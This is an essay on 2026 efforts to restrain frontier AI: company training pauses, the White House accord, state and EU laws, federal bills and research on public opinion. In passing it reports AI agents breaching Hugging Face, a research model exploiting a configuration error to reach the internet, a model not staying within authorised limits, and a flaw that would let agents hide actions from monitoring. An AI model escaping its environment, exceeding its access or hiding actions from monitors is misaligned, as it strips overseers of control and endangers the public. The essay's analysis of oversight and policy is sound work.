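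OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was moving resources to safety work.

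The July march on OpenAI's offices and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter also came before this pause, so judging by the dates alone, either could have influenced it. But OpenAI said it would use the time to secure its research environments, expand its monitoring of models' reasoning and work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). Those are sensible responses to agents that attacked the wrong target, and OpenAI offered nothing like the international halt that the marchers wanted.

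Anthropic followed on 31 August, announcing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its models had been involved in incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe, so an accident is again the most likely cause of the pause.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

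On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

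Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate, but public opinion is not among his reasons. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had already made safety concerns mainstream, so Amodei's essay was likely to be well received. If he is right, public attention made it easier for Amodei to publish the essay, even if it did not change his mind.

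The plan had three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first alone. It promised to give independent evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

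Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He said pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. That suggests the breach and the employees' letter had made OpenAI more receptive to pacing before Amodei wrote. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, Alberto reports.

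Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release can stop criminals from misusing a model, but it would not have prevented the July breach, which happened during testing.

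According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to a delay Meta had chosen for itself. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leader stay ahead, which gives Amodei a possible commercial motive. This explains Altman's support less well, since Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI.

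### The second pause, a shelved model and the White House accord

OpenAI's next pause began about a week after the essay, but the company attributed it to another escape. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

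OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September, several days before newspapers reported it. Public anger about this escape cannot have caused the pause, although OpenAI may have expected anger if news of the escape came out and the company had done nothing.

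OpenAI announced only on 23 October that training had resumed. Until then, for about three weeks, outsiders relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

Internal safety tests apparently led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters relayed the news on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In the tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI might have tolerated that result in a quieter year, but after two escapes, a third involving a public product would have been much more embarrassing. Concern for its reputation may therefore have affected how the company acted on the tests.

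The next day, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not list Microsoft, where Suleyman runs AI, among the signatories.

The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board will receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

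None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Zuckerberg, who two weeks earlier had seen no need for an industry-wide slowdown, praised the accord as "a significant positive step". Its contents respond to the summer's breaches and resemble Amodei's call for outside evaluators, not the campaign groups' demands.

### What the companies offered in November

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, when a model acquires its basic abilities. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American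 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

UA.News reports that the delay moved pretraining from November to January. Dozens of engineers had already left capability work for safety, security and compliance teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But its smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time.

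Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for a future law. The legal wait would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's own, probably because a law would also delay its rivals.

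A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on a series of capability thresholds and prove that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They favoured measuring capability with a combination of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word, and other tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist had admitted perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

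Fear of regulation is a more plausible cause here than it was in August. Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted its delay, and Democrats had won both chambers of Congress earlier that month. Lotz noted that calls for new restrictions were growing as power in Washington was about to shift. But Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the election. Amodei also asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, which would be odd if he only wanted to avoid regulation, though he could have wanted to shape a law he thought was coming.

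### Who could have enforced the pauses

The table sets out what each company committed itself to and who could have held it to that.

| Step in 2026 | What the company committed to | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks without part of its reinforcement learning; largest run on hold | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | Several weeks without higher-risk reinforcement learning | Anthropic |
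| OpenAI, September | No training of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No public release in October | OpenAI |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Each company's board |
| Anthropic, November | No pretraining of its next model before January; a 14-day wait after frontier models | Anthropic |

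Outside experts who looked for problems had no power to prolong a pause. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. On 22 October, when training had been under way for three weeks, they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

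Permanent evaluators inside the companies could make it easier to check such claims. But Mowshowitz found that the laboratories were not giving them everything "employee-like access" implied, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator with full access could expose a broken promise but would have no power to stop a training run.

Anthropic's stock market listing makes it riskier for the company to lie about the delay, because shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. Anthropic could still shorten the delay and tell shareholders it had done so.

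OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. It says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). That is a good argument for common rules. But Diario TI points out that OpenAI's own proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

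### Does voluntary restraint help or hinder a law?

Voluntary steps can spread quickly. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators on 12 September, OpenAI matched the promise within days, and by the end of the month six companies had agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". The pauses also give legislators a precedent to cite when they are told that no company could stop training, since OpenAI stopped for 11 days.

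On this view, public pressure and voluntary restraint help each other, because companies try out measures that governments can later make compulsory. The accord's signatories accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Sceptics think the companies' promises give politicians an excuse to wait. Trump refused in September to slow AI down, then signed an accord that let him show concern about safety without limiting the pace of development. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

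Amodei agrees with part of that. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants federal law to leave states free to go further, so it would be unfair to accuse him of trying to prevent all regulation. The stronger worry is that voluntary measures will determine what a law contains. Amodei's five principles include risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a speed limit, and Anthropic has already taken first steps towards them. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If Congress started from his essay, it might require roughly what Anthropic is willing to do and leave out what PauseAI wants.

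The pauses did not stop legislators from proposing tougher measures. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bills to ban superintelligence around the time of OpenAI's second pause, and Alex Sobel's British bill came a week after Anthropic announced its own pause. It is too early to tell whether the companies' promises will reduce support for such bills. But in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by publishing a new policy. If the same duty had been in a statute, the company would have had to persuade a legislature to repeal it.

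## What has become binding law

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had enacted rules specifically for companies that develop frontier AI. Most of the rules require companies to publish safety plans, report accidents or hire auditors. None limits a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. The US Congress and the British Parliament have passed no comparable law.

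| Law | Key date | What it requires of frontier developers | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents | Disclosure and incident reports |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Nothing; the laws set standards for auditors | Voluntary audits |
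| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure and incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Outside audits of large developers | Audits |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Disclosure, incident reports and some control over release |

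### California's second attempt

The California legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and build in a way to shut a large model down completely before training it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would also have required yearly outside audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing costs, rising to 30% for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It remains the closest any American state has come to controlling how companies train frontier models.

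Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations. After they reported in June 2025, Wiener's office changed his next bill, SB 53, to match their advice more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom signed the bill that September.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack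 without human oversight, or escaping control.

When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of using models internally, and the office keeps those reports confidential. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

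The company decides what its framework contains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company must follow its own framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. A company that had written such a pledge into its framework could withdraw it just as easily.

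The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In the text reproduced by the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, with one exception. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face breach, the most important AI accident of 2026, might not meet any of these definitions.

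California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for the main duties. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. The committee reports that legislators dropped both, along with several other provisions, to address opponents' concerns.

Three campaign groups sponsored the bill that became this law, which in California means that they promoted it alongside its author. They were Encode Justice (now Encode AI), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it.

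The bill, which was later weakened, might not have existed without its sponsors. But experts supplied much of its content, and legislators had learned from the governor's veto the year before how much he would accept. National opinion on AI barely moved between the veto and the signature, so a change in public concern does little to explain why the first bill failed and the second passed.

### New York, Illinois and a market for auditors

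New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, Alex Bores's RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have prohibited companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if their own safety plans allowed the release. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace most of it with duties similar to California's. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Companies still have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

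The law became famous through the fight between Leading the Future and Public First over Bores's run for Congress, but most of that fight came after Hochul had settled the law's terms. Bores had gotten the strict version through the legislature, but he had no control over what she would sign.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, arguing that more capable systems needed new standards. A year earlier, California legislators had removed a much slower audit requirement to satisfy industry critics. The companies' support is a more visible cause of the Illinois law than any public campaign, though they may have expected an audit rule anyway and preferred to help write it.

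OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 lets California recognise independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on independence and integrity. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like much of SB 53, carries out a recommendation from Newsom's expert group.

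The two laws could still matter later. Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects them to lead to "more required or expected audits". A legislature can more easily require audits once there are qualified auditors to do them.

### Europe has stronger powers, and Britain has none

The EU's AI Act is the strictest law on frontier models that any of these governments has enacted. Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must document how the model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

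These duties began on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

The Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Of all the laws, this comes closest to Suleyman's idea of people being able to say no. But the power covers only the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from sale in Europe and continue developing it in California.

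The Act fits poorly with the claim that restraint has to begin with public demand. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before PauseAI existed, and negotiators were discussing general-purpose AI before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Non-profits, including FLI, lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules, but the European Parliament insisted on legal duties.

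Negotiators added the EU AI Act's special rules for systemic risk in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of wide public debate. The Act shows that officials and experts can start a binding law without a mass movement, but they might not have finished the same law if the public had paid no attention.

Britain has no law of this kind, and ControlAI's campaign has not yet led to a duty that a British court could enforce against a frontier developer. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation, and Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence lacks government support.

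### The attempts to override state laws

State laws matter so much in the United States partly because Congress has twice refused to block them. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation to President Trump's main budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, argued that state rules would hold back market growth.

State attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators objected to a ban on state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Child safety, consumer and civil rights groups also objected, as did organisations that defend states' rights. A conservative who wanted to protect children from chatbots could oppose the ban alongside a progressive worried about discrimination in hiring, without agreeing on what an AI law should contain.

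On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the original opposition, because Cruz, who had backed the ban, voted to remove it once his side had clearly lost. Still, the vote is the clearest case since 2023 of broad opposition stopping a national AI policy.

It is better evidence for organised pressure than for a mass movement. Most of the named opponents were officials or established groups, and state legislators had an obvious interest in keeping their powers. The opponents also had an easier task than campaigners for a new law, since they only needed the Senate to leave existing rules alone.

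Republican leaders tried again that November, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put the ban in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump endorsed the idea and warned that 50 different sets of rules would let China catch up in AI. The Democratic senator Brian Schatz called it a "poison pill". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this attempt failed too.

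#### Pressure without a statute

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. States with laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out within days of the order. But a state may still decide that keeping a law is not worth a lawsuit or a loss of funding. The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some Trump supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

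The administration got its best result in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act was the broadest state law on AI at the time, though it covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending rather than frontier AI. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

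The lawsuits probably contributed, but they were not the only cause. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and Colorado had already delayed its start. The state was seeking changes before the Justice Department got involved.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's original one as invalid wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to override state law.

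Other states continued to legislate. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

The industry has a case for a single national rule. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A small company selling the same product in every state could spend a lot complying with different rules. CCIA also claims that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The case is weaker for frontier laws like SB 53, which cover a handful of very rich companies and largely resemble one another.

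### The FRONTIER Act

The federal government has not written general safety rules for frontier models. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. The year's strongest federal restraint came from export controls, an older national security power. These controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for weeks.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the main bipartisan proposal on 4 June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, borrowed California's definition of catastrophic risk and its $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers would have to give licensed auditors full access to records, staff and systems every six months, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

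In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Both this restriction and the federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The draft split the groups that wanted regulation from the companies that wanted one national standard. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two industry associations supported it, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, objected to its limits on states. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

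Brad Carson, who leads both Public First and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that ARI was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state that week, asking her to oppose such a move.

The draft was divided into several bills so that it would not have to pass through up to eight committees at once. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish risk plans, report incidents and undergo independent reviews.

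The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", Crowell & Moring explain. No American frontier AI law included such a power when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill. Unlike the European Commission's power over sales, an order could stop a company from training a model or using it in its own research. However, the secretary would have to be willing to act before the harm occurred, and Trump had said he would not stifle AI.

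The July bill would have limited state laws less broadly than the June draft. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that changed the clause to "floor preemption", under which federal law replaces weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones in place. New York, for instance, could keep its 72-hour deadline if federal law allowed companies more time.

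A floor could be hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. If a state demanded faster incident reports but less thorough audits, someone would have to decide which law gave more protection.

The changes are some of the best evidence that pressure can alter a federal bill. The campaigners had a specific objection, and Trahan largely accepted it. But Democrats won the House between July and November, which gave her much less reason to compromise with Republicans. The narrower clause in July is therefore better evidence of the campaign's influence than the floor in November, though the drafters may have had other reasons for narrowing the clause too.

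The bill may also have lost its Republican author because of the new version. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. She also planned to add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December. At the end of November, Trahan still had not released the full text of the new version. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

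### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their ban would be permanent, so it is stricter than the prohibition proposed in FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, which could be lifted if scientists and the public were satisfied.

The sponsors' description of superintelligence has changed. Their first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models arguably do already. By the time they introduced the bill, they were describing superintelligence as an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders,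 Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Crowell & Moring's summary of the bill gives a more practical list of criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. These are easier to test than general intelligence, but the definition's reach depends on how many a system must meet. If one were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face might already count as superintelligence. If all were required, a company could build something extremely dangerous that lacked only one.

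The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and could review models. The department would monitor frontier systems from training onwards, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would need its approval to release advanced systems.

Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

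An American pause would not stop foreign developers. The bill would therefore also make international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls part of US policy, though Congress cannot make China accept a treaty.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

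Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, co-sponsored the ban. He also planned a narrower bill prohibiting models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards were in place. Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, planned a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down, much like a provision in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

The ban has never had much chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, where both versions were still in committee in November. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced it, Trump told the United Nations that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence".

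## Why majority support has produced little binding law

Since 2023, majorities of Americans have told pollsters they want AI slowed or better regulated, yet by December 2026 Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier models. Politicians, campaigners and scholars offer explanations ranging from voters' other priorities to fear of China. The gap is less surprising than it may seem, because American majorities often don't get the policies they say they want.

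### How often majorities get their way

In 2012, the political scientists Jeff Lax and Justin Phillips measured how often state policy matched majority opinion. According to a summary on Good Authority, a political science site, they estimated public support in each state for 39 policies in areas such as abortion, law enforcement and education. State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, although a state was more likely to have a policy if more of its residents wanted it. Both findings can be true. For example, if support for a policy ranged from 51% to 75% across the states, and only states above 65% adopted it, policy would follow opinion closely, but many states would still lack a policy that most of their residents wanted.

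*Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy* (Matsusaka) found that state policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time on ten issues across all 50 states, nine points better than random choice. The match rate was 17 to 19 percent higher in states that allow citizens' initiatives, the process residents used to start more than half of November's data centre measures. Matsusaka (2024) compared 4,094 legislators' votes with majority opinion in their districts, using 32 laws from nine states where citizens can force a public vote on a new law. Individual legislators did slightly better than state policy overall, siding with the majority 66% of the time (also reported in the published article, Matsusaka 2025).

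*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, made the bolder claim that average citizens have little or no independent influence on national policy. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether each change happened within four years. They compared the influence of people in the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile, and organised interest groups. Each group's preferences predicted policy when considered alone. With all three in one regression, the coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficients for affluent people and interest groups were still 0.76 and 0.56. If Gilens and Page are right, large majorities for AI regulation would achieve little or nothing unless richer people or organised groups wanted it too.

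But middle-income and affluent people mostly agree, which makes their influence hard to separate. Their preferences correlate at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) created artificial data with the 0.78 correlation and gave middle-income people just over half as much influence as the affluent. The regression wrongly estimated middle-income influence at almost zero in more than a fifth of his trials. He also pointed out that Gilens and Page's model explains less than 10% of the variation in outcomes.

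In research that he began alone, Gilens tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten points. In a newer criticism, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears in the combined data.

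A hypothetical example shows how combining different kinds of policies can hide the influence of the poor. Suppose a policy that the affluent favour more than the poor do has a 40% chance of passing if 30% of the poor support it, and a 50% chance if half do. A policy that the affluent favour less has a 30% chance if half of the poor support it, and a 40% chance if 70% do. In both cases, more support among the poor improves the policy's chances. But if policies are split evenly between the two types, the combined chance is 40% at every level of support, and the poor appear to have no influence.

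Enns found that policy followed the preferences of the public as a whole, even after he accounted for interest groups. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), a reply to an earlier article by Enns, Gilens accepted that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but argued that this may be because richer people want the same things.

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the new result changes the political conclusion. Gelman still thought that "rich people rule", and Enns agreed that political influence rises towards the very top. The surveys cannot settle the question, because the answers of a family at the 90th percentile reveal nothing about a couple who can give a super PAC $25 million. Such a family earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two Californian schoolteachers.

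The raw success rates are more useful for assessing AI regulation, because they don't depend on who is right about influence. Of the 1,779 proposed changes, 588 (33%) happened within four years. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans wanted a change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% when at least 80% of the affluent wanted it. Most majorities for AI regulation have been smaller than 80%. The comparison is rough, since many AI poll questions aren't about a specific measure, but by these rates a little over three years without a federal law is not unusual.

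### Voters had other priorities

A legislator can safely ignore a majority whose members vote on other issues. Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched opinion more often on salient issues. The sociologist Paul Burstein reached a similar conclusion in his 2003 review of published research, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms the overall gap between opinion and policy with newer data, but finds some improvement on seven prominent health and immigration issues. States were also more likely to move towards the majority's position when the majority was large.

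Large majorities supported restraint on AI long before it became a prominent public concern, and even in 2026 hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. Data centres were a more prominent concern because they affected people's electricity bills. The law on data centres' grid costs and building permits passed nine weeks after senators introduced it, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was still being rewritten in November. Both bills faced the same Congress and president, but the data centre bill also gave companies faster permits, so public concern was not the only difference between them.

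Laws can pass even when an issue has low salience. California and New York passed frontier AI laws in 2025, when few people were basing their votes on AI. If most voters are not paying attention, the decision falls to those who are, and in those states some of them wanted a law.

The 2026 election weakened this explanation, particularly for Democrats. AI came up in an estimated 40% of congressional races, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though many of them may have been thinking only of data centres. The difference between the parties matters because Democrats cannot pass most laws without some Republican votes.

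### The votes in the new Congress

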